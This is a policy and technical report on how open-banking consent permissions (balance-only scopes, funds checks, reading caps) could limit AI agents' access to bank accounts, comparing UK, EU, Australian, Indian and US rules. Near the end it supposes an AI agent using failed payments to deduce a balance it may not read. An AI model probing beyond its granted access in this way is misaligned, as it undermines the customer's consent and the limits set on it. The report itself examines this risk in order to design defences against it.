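# Open-banking consent as a model for AI agents' access to bank accounts

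## Bank accounts, consent and AI agents: the background

A person who wants an AI agent to look after their money has to decide what the agent may see and do. An AI agent here is software that uses a language model to decide its next steps and can take actions such as calling a bank's interface. It might monitor a current account and warn that Friday's rent will not clear, move £200 out of savings to cover the gap, or search two years of spending for subscriptions worth cancelling. These jobs need different amounts of access, but sharing a password, the oldest way of letting someone else into an account, grants all of it at once.

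Open banking is the set of rules and technical standards under which a bank gives a third party access to a customer's account with the customer's consent. Over 80 countries have some form of it, according to *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Open banking offers a precedent for AI agents because customers can choose which account information a company can read, and permission to read does not include permission to make payments.

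### From shared passwords to consent

Before open banking, a company that wanted to show customers all their accounts on one screen usually asked for their online-banking usernames and passwords. Its software then logged in as the customer and copied the figures off the page, a practice known as screen scraping. The World Bank's *The Role of Consumer Consent in Open Banking* (2021) lists the drawbacks, including that the customer had no way to revoke the access. Changing the password cut off the company, but it also locked out every other service the customer had given the password to. The bank often could not tell the company's software from the customer.

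Open banking replaced the shared password with an application programming interface, or API. *Behind the Numbers* (2025), by Open Banking Limited, the body that maintains the UK standard, describes an API as a set of rules for letting software systems exchange information. A bank publishes a fixed list of requests that it will answer. When a company sends one, the bank returns only the answer to that request, and the company never receives the customer's password. The World Bank notes that APIs are expensive, give banks more control and leave financial technology companies with less flexibility than scraping did. Scraping therefore still has some appeal, and an agent that can operate a web browser makes it easy again. The user types in a password and the agent logs in, so none of the graded permissions apply.

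Open banking was originally designed to increase competition, not to restrain software that makes its own decisions. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that larger banks faced too little competition and smaller ones struggled to grow, partly because only a customer's own bank could use that customer's data. The European Union's revised Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, gave approved third parties the right to access a customer's account if the customer agreed.

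Consent is also central because banks owe their customers a legal duty of confidentiality, and the customer's consent is one of the recognised exceptions to it. In English law, the duty goes back to the Tournier case of 1924. In that judgment, as the World Bank quotes it, the state of a customer's account and the customer's transactions are separate things that a banker must keep private. Open banking later made it possible to share one without the other.

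### The four roles

The customer owns the account and gives or withholds consent. The bank holds the account and must answer valid requests, but it has no duty to send data unless asked.

An account information service, or aggregator, is a company permitted to read a customer's account data at one or more banks, but not to move money. Budgeting apps are the familiar example. A payment initiation service is a company permitted to start a payment from a customer's account at the customer's request, for instance when a shopper pays a retailer without using a card. Only approved companies can use the system, and one company can hold both permissions.

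The World Bank describes payment initiation services as having "read-write" access. These services can change something in an account, while an aggregator can only view it. But the phrase could mislead a designer, because permission to make a payment does not necessarily let a company browse the account's history. Under PSD2, a payment initiation service may not ask for data beyond what the payment needs.

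An AI agent does not clearly fit any of these roles. It acts for the customer but runs on a company's computers, and the bank deals with whichever approved company makes the request on the agent's behalf.

### One consent, step by step

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting service to read a current account. The sequence in the UK runs as follows.

1. Request. The company tells the customer what it wants. Open Banking Limited's *Consent* (2026), which gives companies recommended wording, has five parts: why the company needs the data, what the customer gets in return, which data it needs, for how long, and whether the customer agrees. The company also lodges the request with the bank as a list of permissions.
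2. Redirect. The company passes the customer to the bank's own app or website.
3. Authentication. The bank checks who the customer is, by its own methods and on its own screens. The customer picks the accounts to share and confirms.
4. Access token. The bank returns the customer to the company with a one-time code, and the company exchanges the code for an access token. This is a digital credential, issued after consent, that the bank checks on each request and that carries the permissions granted.
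5. Data call. The company sends the token along with a request, such as a request for the balance. The bank checks that the token is valid and covers what the company has asked for, then answers or refuses.

An access token's scope is the set of data and actions it allows. If the scope covers only balances, the bank's computers return the balance but refuse a request for the list of transactions, however the company words it. This enforcement is the most attractive part of the consent model for anyone designing an agent. An instruction such as "do not look at my transactions" works only if the language model follows it, while a token that doesn't cover transactions blocks access to them even if the language model misunderstands or someone tricks it.

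The check in the third step normally has to meet a legal standard called strong customer authentication. It must confirm that the customer is present, using at least two of something they know, something they have and something inherent to them, such as a fingerprint. A password and a code from the customer's phone would do, as would the phone and a fingerprint. European and UK rules generally require this, with exemptions, when a customer accesses a payment account online or starts an electronic payment.

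Strong customer authentication shows that a person was present at the moment permission was given. Once the bank has issued the token, the company can fetch data while the customer is away, as budgeting services need to do, and the earlier check can't show that the customer would approve of each later use. If the customer has given an agent both the password and access to the messages where the codes arrive, the check no longer shows even that a person was present.

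Customers may not read what they agree to. The World Bank cites a 2008 estimate from Carnegie Mellon University that an average internet user would need 76 working days to read the privacy policies they come across in a year, and it concludes that consent alone cannot protect people's data. An open-banking request is far shorter than a privacy policy, but most customers will probably accept it as the company presents it, so the option to grant narrow permissions protects them mainly when the company asks for narrow ones.

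### What the precedent is

The UK system's records reflect this separation. Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* reports the reliability of each bank's interface by type of request, with separate entries for balances, transactions, direct debits, standing orders, saved payees, payments and funds checks. In a funds check, the bank answers yes or no to whether a stated amount is available, without disclosing the balance. Each level in a graded set of permissions like this is a permission tier, and the standard has a code for each permission to read data.

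One of these tiers is the balance-only permission, which lets the third party fetch an account's balance but not its list of transactions. People sometimes mistake this option for a general rule, but aggregators may read transactions if the customer consents, and most of the services people know depend on it. Open Banking Limited gives companies four sample requests for personal customers, covering money management, lending, automatic overdraft borrowing and debt advice. In all four, the company asks to analyse the customer's income and spending, which it could not do from a balance alone.

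The requesting company usually chooses the tier, and the customer then accepts or declines. An agent is therefore not limited to balances unless someone requests that tier, and the company that builds the agent may have commercial reasons to request more.

An AI product can have broad access to read a customer's bank accounts without permission to make payments. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI let some American subscribers link their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot make changes to the accounts, according to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*. Quartz (2026) also describes the link as read-only.

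### Why the question matters now

Open banking is now widely used in the UK. Open Banking Limited announced in July 2026 that the country's nine largest banking groups had handled more than one billion open-banking payments. Joachim, a data scientist at the same body, counted 351 million payments in 2025, roughly a third of that total and 57% more than in 2024. There were 18.81 million user connections in June 2026, up from 16.5 million in December 2025. Someone who uses open banking through two brands counts as two connections, so there are fewer users than connections.

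Most open-banking requests are to read account data. In October 2026, banks answered 2.44 billion requests for account information and 182 million related to payments, a ratio of about 13 to one, according to Open Banking Limited. In June, 7.73 million of the 40.16 million payments were variable recurring payments, for which a customer gives a third party standing permission to make repeated payments within limits the customer has set, without approving each one. Variable recurring payments are the closest thing in the existing system to what a bill-paying agent would need.

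Meanwhile, AI agents have started to spend money. Subscribers in the United States can use a wallet in ChatGPT to approve purchases by Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

The fullest official treatment of where this leads is the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) orders the possibilities by how much the person still does. At one end, the person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI compares options and the person decides, or the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors the results. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become fully autonomous, but he expects people's work to shift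 from carrying out tasks towards setting boundaries and granting permissions.

Most people in the UK do not yet want to give AI access to their bank data. The polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts for the review in April 2026, and the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* contains the full results. When asked whether they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, 13% said yes, 70% said no and the rest did not know. The most common worry, shared by 68%, was misuse of personal or financial data. Tools such as ChatGPT gave reliable financial information or advice according to 26%, while 36% disagreed. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if they acted on a general-purpose AI tool's investment advice and it went wrong.

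Yonder also described imaginary services at three levels of independence and asked people whether they would use them. Across all the services, 36% would use an AI that only made recommendations, 30% one that acted with permission each time, and 20% one that acted alone on instructions set in advance. For moving money between accounts, the figures were lower, at 24%, 21% and 16%. These figures only partly support Yonder's conclusion that people like AI least where it directly controls moving money. Much of the reluctance seems to begin with letting the AI watch the accounts. At the first level of the money-moving service, the AI only watches the accounts, warns of trouble and leaves any action to the customer, yet about three quarters of people did not say they would use it. Full independence lowered the share who would by only another eight points, compared with 22 points for managing insurance.

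Respondents were answering about products that mostly did not exist, and their answers may change as people get used to real ones. Among the 769 people in the survey who already used AI for some personal finance task, 14% said they gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. The question about real-time access also covered "your banking and financial data" as a whole, so the results don't show how many of the 70% who refused would let an agent see only a balance.

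## How the balance-only permission works

In the UK, a company that wants to see a customer's balance without seeing their spending asks the bank for two permission codes, ReadBalances and ReadAccountsBasic. The second is needed because Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, the technical rules for reading accounts, requires every request to include permission to read at least basic account information. The company uses that information to find out which accounts it can ask about.

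### The UK permission codes

Basic account information is minimal and includes the account's currency and any nickname the customer has given it, such as "Household". The alternative code, ReadAccountsDetail, adds the account name, sort code and account number. An agent that only monitors a balance doesn't need these, so its designer should probably leave them out.

ReadBalances has a single version rather than separate basic and detailed ones. It covers the amount, the currency, whether the account is in credit or overdrawn, the date and time, and any credit line, such as an arranged overdraft. It also gives the type of balance, because banks calculate several. The "interim available" balance is the money the customer can use at that moment, while the "expected" balance projects the end-of-day figure from booked and pending items. An agent that confuses the two could be wrong about whether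 Friday's rent will clear. Repeated balance readings can also reveal more about spending than the customer expects.

To read transactions, the company must choose how much detail it wants (ReadTransactionsBasic or ReadTransactionsDetail) and which direction of payment (ReadTransactionsCredits for money coming in, ReadTransactionsDebits for money going out, or both). If a request has a level of detail but no direction, or the reverse, the bank must reject it. The basic permission covers amounts, dates and references. The detailed permission adds who paid or received the money, merchant details and a description of the payment.

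These codes allow fairly fine distinctions. A company that needs to confirm a salary could ask for detailed credits without seeing what the customer spends. A service that adds up monthly outgoings could ask for basic debits, which show the amounts without the payees' details, although a payment reference can sometimes identify the payee.

Leaving out a permission code does not always withhold the data it covers. ReadTransactionsDetail can include a running balance after each transaction, so a company without ReadBalances may still learn the balance. The main code to exclude from a balance-only permission is ReadStatementsDetail, which lets the company download the statement file if the bank makes one available. Bank statements normally list transactions. Direct debits, standing orders, scheduled payments and saved payees also have their own codes. Anyone checking that an agent has balance-only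 access should therefore read the whole list of permissions, not just confirm that the transaction codes are missing.

The company can also limit how far back it may read transactions and set an expiry date for the consent. Both are optional, and a consent with no expiry date may last indefinitely. The expiry date applies to every permission in the consent, so if an agent needs access to balances for a year and transactions for a week, the company has to set up two consents. The UK standard allows this even for the same account.

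Balances seem to have a separate request as much to keep the design simple as to protect privacy. Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Specification*, an older version of the same rules, says that a balance would not usually have its own web address. The designers gave it one because they thought this was easier to understand than an add-on to the account record.

### A balance-only request and the bank's replies

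Suppose a customer wants an agent to warn them when their current account falls below £200. The company that runs the agent lodges this consent with the bank:

```
POST /account-access-consents

{
  "Data": {
    "Permissions": ["ReadAccountsBasic", "ReadBalances"],
    "ExpirationDateTime": "2027-03-31T00:00:00+00:00"
  },
  "Risk": {}
}
```

The bank replies with an identifier for the consent. Once the customer has approved the request and the company has its access token, the company's first call is always for the list of accounts, which gives it the bank's own identifier for the current account. Here the identifier is 22289, and the figures are invented. The company can now ask for the balance, and the main part of the bank's reply looks like this:

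```
GET /accounts/22289/balances

{
  "AccountId": "22289",
  "Amount": {"Amount": "412.60", "Currency": "GBP"},
  "CreditDebitIndicator": "Credit",
  "Type": "InterimAvailable",
  "DateTime": "2026-12-04T09:15:00+00:00"
}
```

Next, the company uses the same token to ask for the same account's transactions:

```
GET /accounts/22289/transactions
```

The bank must reject a request for transactions because the consent doesn't include permission to see them. It usually replies with the web error 403 ("forbidden") and no account data. If the agent later needs transactions to explain why the balance fell, the company has to ask the customer for a new consent.

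A limit on dates works differently. If the customer has agreed to share three months of transactions and the company asks for a year, the bank can return just the three months. Open Banking Limited warns that missing transactions do not mean none took place. The bank may state the first and last dates available but doesn't have to. An agent could easily misread the gap and tell a customer that they had no subscriptions last winter, when it had no permission to see transactions from then.

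In the UK, an auditor can't tell from the access token alone what an agent can see. The token's label is just "accounts", whether the company can read one balance or the customer's full history. The detailed permissions are in the consent record, where the bank checks them, so the auditor has to look up that record too.

### What the customer sees

Customers see plain-English headings, called data clusters, instead of the permission codes. Open Banking Limited's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) groups the permissions into these clusters, and both the company and the bank must use its wording. ("AIS" stands for account information service.) The clusters affect only what appears on the screen, while the bank enforces the individual permissions.

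The balance is in a cluster called "Your Account Details", along with the account name, account number, sort code and long card number. Spending is in "Your Account Transactions". Direct debits, standing orders and saved payees are in "Your Regular Payments".

A customer who receives a balance-only request therefore sees the heading "Your Account Details" and has to open it to find "Your account balance". A request for the account number without the balance would show the same heading. The main sign that the company will not see the customer's spending is that another heading is missing, which is easy to overlook for someone who has never seen a fuller request. Finer choices about transactions, such as sharing incoming payments only, are also visible only after the customer opens a heading.

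Open Banking Limited reports that in its customer research, grouping permissions into clusters and adding a layer of description helped people understand what they were agreeing to share, though it gives no figures. The finding supports using clusters, but it doesn't show that people can tell a balance-only request from a wider one. The company behind an agent could help by adding a sentence of its own, such as "We will not be able to see your transactions".

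### The Berlin Group standard

Many banks in continental Europe use a standard from the Berlin Group, which brings together banks, banking associations and payment schemes. The group's *NextGenPSD2 XS2A Framework Implementation Guidelines* (2019) provide for three rights, called "accounts", "balances" and "transactions". A company with the "balances" or "transactions" right automatically gets "accounts" too. Unlike the UK's permissions, these rights don't separate credits from debits.

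The Berlin Group standard is more flexible than the UK's in that it allows a company to request different rights for different accounts. In one sample request, a company asks for the balances of three accounts, but for transactions from only one of them and a card. In the UK, a consent's permissions apply to every account the customer selects, so the company would need two consents to do the same.

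Someone might want an agent to read the spending on their current account but only the balance of their savings. In the UK, the company running the agent can lodge two consents. Under the Berlin Group standard, a company that needs continuing access has to put both permissions into one consent, because its earlier recurring consent expires when the customer authorises a new one.

Each request also states how long the consent should last and how many times a day the company may read the data without involving the customer. The limit is four such readings a day unless the bank and the company agree otherwise, so an agent that checks a balance in the background could miss a dip between readings. The bank refuses access if the type of data, the duration or the frequency doesn't match the consent.

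There are three ways to set up a consent:

- Detailed consent. The company names the accounts and the rights it wants, and the bank shows these details to the customer for approval. Every bank that uses the standard must support this for named accounts. The company has to know the account numbers already.
- Global consent. The company asks for all the account information that PSD2 makes available, on all of the customer's accounts. The customer can only accept or refuse. Banks may choose whether to support it.
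- Bank-offered consent. The company leaves the accounts blank and asks the bank to settle the details with the customer. Support is again optional. A bank that does support it may let the customer choose accounts and rights, or it may just offer a global consent.

The guidelines include another option, in which a company asks for a list of all the customer's available accounts with their balances, without naming any account in advance. This would suit many agents because it would show the customer's cash but no transactions, but banks don't have to support this request either.

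### Australia, India and North America

Australia's Consumer Data Right also separates balances from transactions, but its narrowest cluster of banking data includes the account's name and type as well as its balance. Account numbers, interest rates and fees are in a second cluster, and transactions are in a third. Regular payments and saved payees each have their own cluster.

India has three types of consent. "Profile" covers who the account holder is, "summary" covers the state of the account, including its current balance, and "transactions" covers the payments. Summary consent covers more than the UK's balance permission, because it can include details such as the branch and the date the account was opened.

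The term "account aggregator" has a different meaning in India, where it refers to a licensed company that manages the customer's consent and passes data from the bank to the company that requested it. The bank encrypts the data so that the requesting company can read it but the account aggregator can't. This arrangement doesn't limit what the requesting company sees. If that company is the one behind an AI agent, its access still depends on the type of consent it requested.

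In North America, many banks and data companies use a standard from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body. The standard's basic account cluster identifies the account without giving a balance. The detailed account cluster includes the balance, along with information such as credit limits and interest rates. Transactions are in a separate cluster. FDX therefore allows a balance-only permission, but it discloses more than the UK's narrowest version.

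| Standard | Narrowest permission that includes a balance | What else it discloses | How it handles transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | ReadAccountsBasic with ReadBalances | Currency, nickname and any credit line | Separate codes for basic or detailed data, and for credits or debits |
| Berlin Group | "Balances" | Basic account information | A separate right, set account by account |
| Australia | Cluster for account name, type and balance | Account name and type | A separate cluster |
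| India | "Summary" | Details such as branch and opening date | A separate consent type |
| FDX | Detailed account cluster | Details such as credit limits and interest rates | A separate cluster |

### Who chooses the tier

In the UK, the customer can only accept or reject the company's list of permissions as a whole, and the bank must not change it. The customer chooses which accounts to share, so they can hide an account's transactions by leaving that account out, but then the company won't see its balance either.

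A bank could seemingly give customers more control by adding a page where they could untick "transactions" and leave "balances" ticked. Deutsche Bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to write and interpret the EU's banking rules, whether this was allowed. The answer, numbered 2021_6246, is the EBA's *Change of TPP access rights for AIS consent by the PSU*. (A TPP is a third party, and a PSU is the customer.) The reasoning has four steps:

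1. The EU's technical standards forbid banks to create obstacles to account information services. If a bank checks the consent that a customer has given to an aggregator, that check is an obstacle.
2. Suppose the aggregator has already sent the bank the scope it agreed with the customer. If the bank makes the customer select the scope again on its own page, it is checking that consent, so it has created an obstacle.
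3. If the customer can change the scope on the bank's page, the aggregator may end up with access to different data from what it agreed with the customer. According to the EBA, this would put the aggregator in breach of Article 67(2)(a) of PSD2, which requires the customer's explicit consent.
4. If the customer has not given the aggregator a scope or account details, and the aggregator has sent none to the bank, there is no earlier agreement to check. The customer should then be able to choose both the accounts and the scope on the bank's page, and this is not an obstacle.

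The second step covers banks that force the customer to choose. Deutsche Bank had also described a gentler design, in which the page starts with full access selected and the customer may remove parts of it. The EBA doesn't discuss that design separately, but the third step seems to rule it out. A bank therefore has no safe way to let customers narrow the access they have already agreed with the aggregator.

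The third step is more convincing when the customer widens the scope than when they narrow it. A company that expected balances and transactions but receives only balances has not read anything without consent, though it may be unable to provide its service. Competition is probably a better justification for the rule. Banks compete with many of the companies that ask them for data, and a bank could use a page of extra choices to make a rival's product fail.

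The fourth step allows the Berlin Group's bank-offered consent, in which the company can decide to let the customer make the choice, if the bank supports it. The EBA's answer interprets EU law and does not bind UK banks, but the UK standard has much the same result because it treats consent as an agreement between the customer and the company.

The balance-only tier protects a customer only if the company behind the agent requests nothing more. If the company requests balances and two years of transactions, the customer usually can't reduce the request at the bank. They can refuse it and lose the service, or accept it and trust the company. A designer who wants customers to have a real choice should let them pick permissions on the company's own screens and then request only those from the bank.

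There seem to be no published figures on how often companies ask for balances alone. Counting balance requests would not show this, because a company with permission to read transactions will usually fetch balances as well. Open Banking Limited's sample requests and OpenAI's link to American bank accounts all cover more than balances. These are only examples, but they suggest that balance-only requests are uncommon.

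Deutsche Bank, however, reported in its question that only one third party had raised concerns about customers choosing the access level for each account. Others felt strongly about keeping the choice, and some had asked banks that didn't offer it to add it. This is one bank's account of what companies told it, but it suggests that some of them are willing to let customers share less.

### Duties to ask for no more than necessary

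The customer usually can't narrow a request, so the law has to limit the company making it. Under Article 67 of PSD2, an account information service may read only the accounts the customer has designated, and may use, access or store data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. EU and UK data protection law also generally requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

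Australia's rules have a more specific data minimisation principle, under which a company must not seek to collect more data, or data from a longer period, than it reasonably needs to provide the service. An agent that only warns of a low balance would have trouble justifying a request for transactions. A budgeting agent might justify a few months of transactions but not several years.

All these duties depend on how the company describes its service. A low-balance alert needs an obviously limited set of data, but a company whose assistant promises to answer any question about the customer's money can claim to need almost everything. In Europe, the bank sees each request before sharing any data, but the rule on obstacles stops it from asking the customer to confirm the scope. Regulators usually deal with an excessive request only afterwards, if they learn of it at all.

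The United States wrote a similar duty into a federal rule, but the rule's future is unclear. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the detailed rule under it in October 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, a company may use a consumer's data only as reasonably necessary for the product or service the consumer requested. Authorisation lasts a year at most, and the company needs separate consent to resell the data or use it for targeted advertising or cross-selling.

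A federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing its open-banking rule, finding that it probably exceeded the bureau's legal powers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). An appeal is on hold while the bureau revises the rule. The largest institutions were supposed to comply by 1 April 2026, but that date passed with "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). Dodd Frank Update's *Court grants CFPB request to stay data privacy rule compliance dates* (2025) reported that the court had already postponed the compliance dates until a year after the litigation ends.

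The CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) notes that such reviews normally take up to 90 days, although the government can extend them. That period ended in early November, but as of early December the proposal's text does not appear to be public, so it is too early to know whether the limit on data use will survive. Consumer Finance Monitor expected most of the original obligations to remain.

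Two of the possible changes could affect AI agents in particular. In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the notice that reopened the rule, the CFPB asked who can act as a consumer's "representative" when requesting data. A narrow definition could shut out the companies that run agents. The CFPB also asked about fees, and Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the bureau intended to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. An agent that checks a balance every few minutes would soon use up a small allowance.

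Two matching bills in New York would limit the data a company can access, use and keep to what is reasonably necessary for its service. Both were still in committee in June 2026. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply a similar test to financial companies, but it would also stop banks from refusing companies that use screen scraping, unless the customer had opted out of that method. A company using it would promise to collect only what it needed, but would hold a password that gives access to everything the customer can see.

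The court order binds only the CFPB, so Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state authorities might argue they can enforce the 2024 rule themselves. The postponed compliance dates would presumably make that harder. For now, what data an American bank shares, and on what terms, depends largely on its contracts with the companies that connect to it. If a customer wants an agent to see only a balance, those contracts must allow that restriction and the company behind the agent must request it.

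## What a balance reveals, and permissions narrower than a balance

A company with a balance-only permission can't ask the bank for a customer's transactions, but it can work some of them out by subtraction. If an agent reads a balance of £1,240.17 in the morning and £1,228.18 in the afternoon, and only one payment left the account in between, that payment was for £11.99. If the balance drops by the same amount around the same date next month, the payment is probably for a subscription.

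The agent doesn't learn who received the money, though it may be able to guess from the amount. Larger amounts are easier to interpret. A rise of £2,300 at the end of every month is probably a salary, and a fall of £850 on the first is probably rent. If the customer loses their job, the agent can see that the salary has stopped.

Electricity meters have the same problem. Software can pick out individual appliances from a household's total consumption because each has a recognisable pattern of power use, according to *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018). Encryption doesn't prevent this, since the company that legitimately receives the readings may be the one drawing the inferences. Similarly, an access token that works as intended still gives the company using it balances that it can subtract from one another.

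### How the leak depends on reading frequency

If the agent rarely reads the balance, several transactions occur between readings and the agent sees only their net effect.

Suppose transactions arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average of L a day. The agent reads the balance k times a day at even intervals, so an average of L/k transactions fall in each interval. For any one transaction, the number of others in the same interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, with a mean of L/k. The probability that there are no others is:

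e^(-L/k)

This is the share of transactions that are alone in their interval, so that subtracting one balance from the next gives their exact amount.

| Average transactions a day | One reading a day | Four a day | One an hour | One every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 78% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 5% | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 8% | 66% | 97% |

A quiet account gives away a larger share of its transactions than a busy one, because each payment has fewer others to hide among.

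The agent can't be certain which changes in the balance come from a single payment. With three transactions and four readings a day, about two thirds of the intervals with any activity contain exactly one transaction, and the rest contain more than one. Repeated changes are easier to identify, because unrelated payments are unlikely to add up to exactly £11.99 every month.

The model is only an illustration. Real spending comes in clusters, so a Saturday shopping trip may put five payments into one interval and leave the rest of the weekend empty. Banks also post some payments in batches, and if several direct debits leave the account together overnight, reading the balance more often won't separate them. The type of balance matters too, because an available balance usually falls as soon as the customer uses a card, while a booked balance may not change until the payment settles.

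No one seems to have published measurements of this leak for bank accounts. The closest evidence comes from the Lightning Network, which carries Bitcoin payments through channels whose balances are supposed to be secret. In *An Empirical Analysis of Privacy in the Lightning Network*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who repeatedly recorded the channels' balances and compared each snapshot with the last. The attacker found 74.1% of payments when the snapshots were one second apart and 66% when they were 32 seconds apart. The share fell as more payments overlapped. These percentages don't carry over to a bank account, because a Lightning payment can change several balances along its route, but the method of subtracting one balance from the next is the same.

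*Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) reports a similar effect with electricity meters, where software becomes much worse at detecting an appliance when readings are too infrequent relative to how long the appliance stays on.

### The European cap of four unattended readings a day

A company that reads an account's balance often enough can learn nearly as much as one with permission to read transaction amounts. A balance-only permission should therefore specify how often the company may read the balance, as well as what it may read.

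The Berlin Group standard's limit of four readings a day comes from Article 36 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the technical standards on authentication under PSD2. The limit doesn't apply when the customer is actively requesting the data. More frequent readings at other times need both the customer's consent and the bank's agreement.

The EBA has explained that each of the four requests may cover both the balance and the transactions, but may include each type of information only once. A company therefore can't fit several balance readings into one request.

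A request is active only if the customer is using the service at the time and does something to ask for the data, such as pressing a refresh button. The EBA says a standing instruction to fetch data whenever possible doesn't count. An agent that checks a balance overnight is therefore subject to the cap, however broad its instructions. A customer who asks the agent for their balance is probably making an active request, but that request is unlikely to cover further checks the agent makes on its own after the customer has left.

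The technical standards allow up to 180 days before the bank must repeat strong customer authentication for this kind of access. Even with the cap, a company could take 720 unattended readings in that time. In the example with three transactions a day, it would learn the exact amounts of about 255 of the 540 transactions.

The UK has kept the cap. The FCA also requires the customer to confirm their consent with the company before it reads data unattended.

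The EU, however, is preparing to drop the numerical limit. Under the April 2026 compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU, a company may read data whether or not the customer is asking for it, if it makes the customer aware beforehand. Banks would have to show customers the dates on which a company accessed their data, but not whether it did so once or 288 times that day.

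The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to hold its second reading (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). PwC Legal says the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so the cap should last until at least autumn 2028.

The Berlin Group standard lets a designer write a lower limit on how often an agent can read an account into the consent, and the bank counts the readings separately for each account. Open Banking Limited's specification has no field for frequency in a UK consent, so the company behind the agent has to enforce any lower limit in its own software. The right frequency depends on the task. An agent may need only one reading, on Thursday evening, to warn about Friday's rent.

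British electricity customers can already choose half-hourly, daily or monthly meter readings for billing, according to ScottishPower's *How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?* The default may matter more than the choice, since many people will leave it alone. The energy regulator Ofgem (2022) described a new framework that starts customers on half-hourly readings and lets households opt out to daily ones. A safer default for an agent would be to read the account infrequently and ask the customer before reading it more often.

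### Funds checks

A funds check is narrower than a balance-only permission because it returns only a yes or no. PSD2 created it for companies that issue payment cards linked to an account at another bank. The customer must have given the bank explicit consent and started a card payment for the amount in question. The bank may not block the money, and the card issuer may not keep the answer or use it for anything else. The EBA clarified in 2018 that the technical standards extend the check to payment initiation services.

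A "yes" doesn't necessarily mean the customer has enough money of their own. According to an Open Banking paper on the UK version of the check, the bank should consider the same information as for a payment the customer made directly, including any agreed overdraft. An agent that misunderstood this could push a customer into borrowing.

A yes-or-no answer can also go out of date quickly. A question to the EBA described a bank that processes payments in batches. The bank might correctly answer yes, but payments already in the queue could use up the money before the new one goes through. The proposed EU regulation keeps the yes-or-no answer for payment initiation services. It also requires the bank to confirm as soon as possible that the payment has gone through or will go through, taking earlier payment orders into account.

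For an agent that only gives warnings, the bigger problem is that the legal right to a funds check depends on a payment. An aggregator can't use it to find out whether Friday's rent will clear. It would need permission to start payments, and the customer would have to be requesting a payment. In Europe, then, a company may need permission to do more with an account to check for funds than to read the balance, even though the check reveals less.

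### How repeated funds checks can find a balance

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a series of them can be used to find the balance. Suppose a customer has £1,240 and the company knows only that the balance is a whole number of pounds below £100,000. The company asks whether £50,000 is available, and the bank says no. It then asks about £25,000 and keeps halving the remaining range. After seven questions, it knows the balance is between about £781 and £1,563.

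The company needs 17 questions to find the exact pound, because 17 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 131,072 possibilities and 16 can distinguish only 65,536. Finding the exact penny takes 24 questions. If the customer has an overdraft, the search finds the total they could spend, including the overdraft. The result may be wrong if money moves in or out of the account during the search.

Kappos and colleagues used this method on the Lightning Network's public test system, trying payments of different sizes to see which ones arrived. They sent at most 24 messages to each computer they targeted and found the balances of 568 of 1,017 channels.

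*Probing Channel Balances in the Lightning Network* (2020) proposes hiding why a payment failed as one defence. But the attack by Kappos and colleagues works without error messages, because the attacker controls the receiving end and can see whether the money arrives. An AI agent that is allowed to make payments but not to read the balance could use failed payments to estimate it in the same way, for example by trying to move different amounts between the customer's own accounts. A limit on funds checks should therefore also cover failed payments.

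A yes-or-no answer about a balance gives the company almost no information if it could have predicted the answer, but halves the range of possible balances if yes and no were equally likely. *Security and Privacy of Lightning Network Payments with Uncertain Channel Balances* (Pickhardt, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2021) uses a probabilistic model to measure how much information payment attempts leak.

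A cap on the number of questions slows the search but may not stop it. If the company can choose any amount, three questions narrow a £100,000 range to £12,500, and ten narrow it to about £98. In six days, at three questions a day, the company could find the balance of a savings account that rarely changes.

Fixing the amounts is more effective. If the customer approves one amount, such as £850 for rent, the agent can learn only whether £850 is available at the moment it asks, however often it asks. With three approved amounts, it can learn only which of four bands the balance is in. PSD2's rule for card issuers has a similar effect, since each check must match a payment that the customer has started. To enforce such a limit for an agent, the bank or aggregator should reject any amount that is neither on the approved list nor attached to a real payment.

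### Threshold alerts and computed answers

An agent that warns about a low balance doesn't need to know the balance. The bank or aggregator can monitor the account and alert the agent when the balance falls below £200. The agent then learns roughly when that happened, but not how far the balance fell. Only the customer should be able to change the threshold, because an agent that could change it freely could find the balance by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

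The UK standard has no permission code for threshold alerts. An aggregator that wants to offer them has to hold a balance-only permission itself and run an ordinary program that passes only the alert to the language model. The customer still has to trust the aggregator, which reads the balances, but the model can't misuse or repeat a figure it never received.

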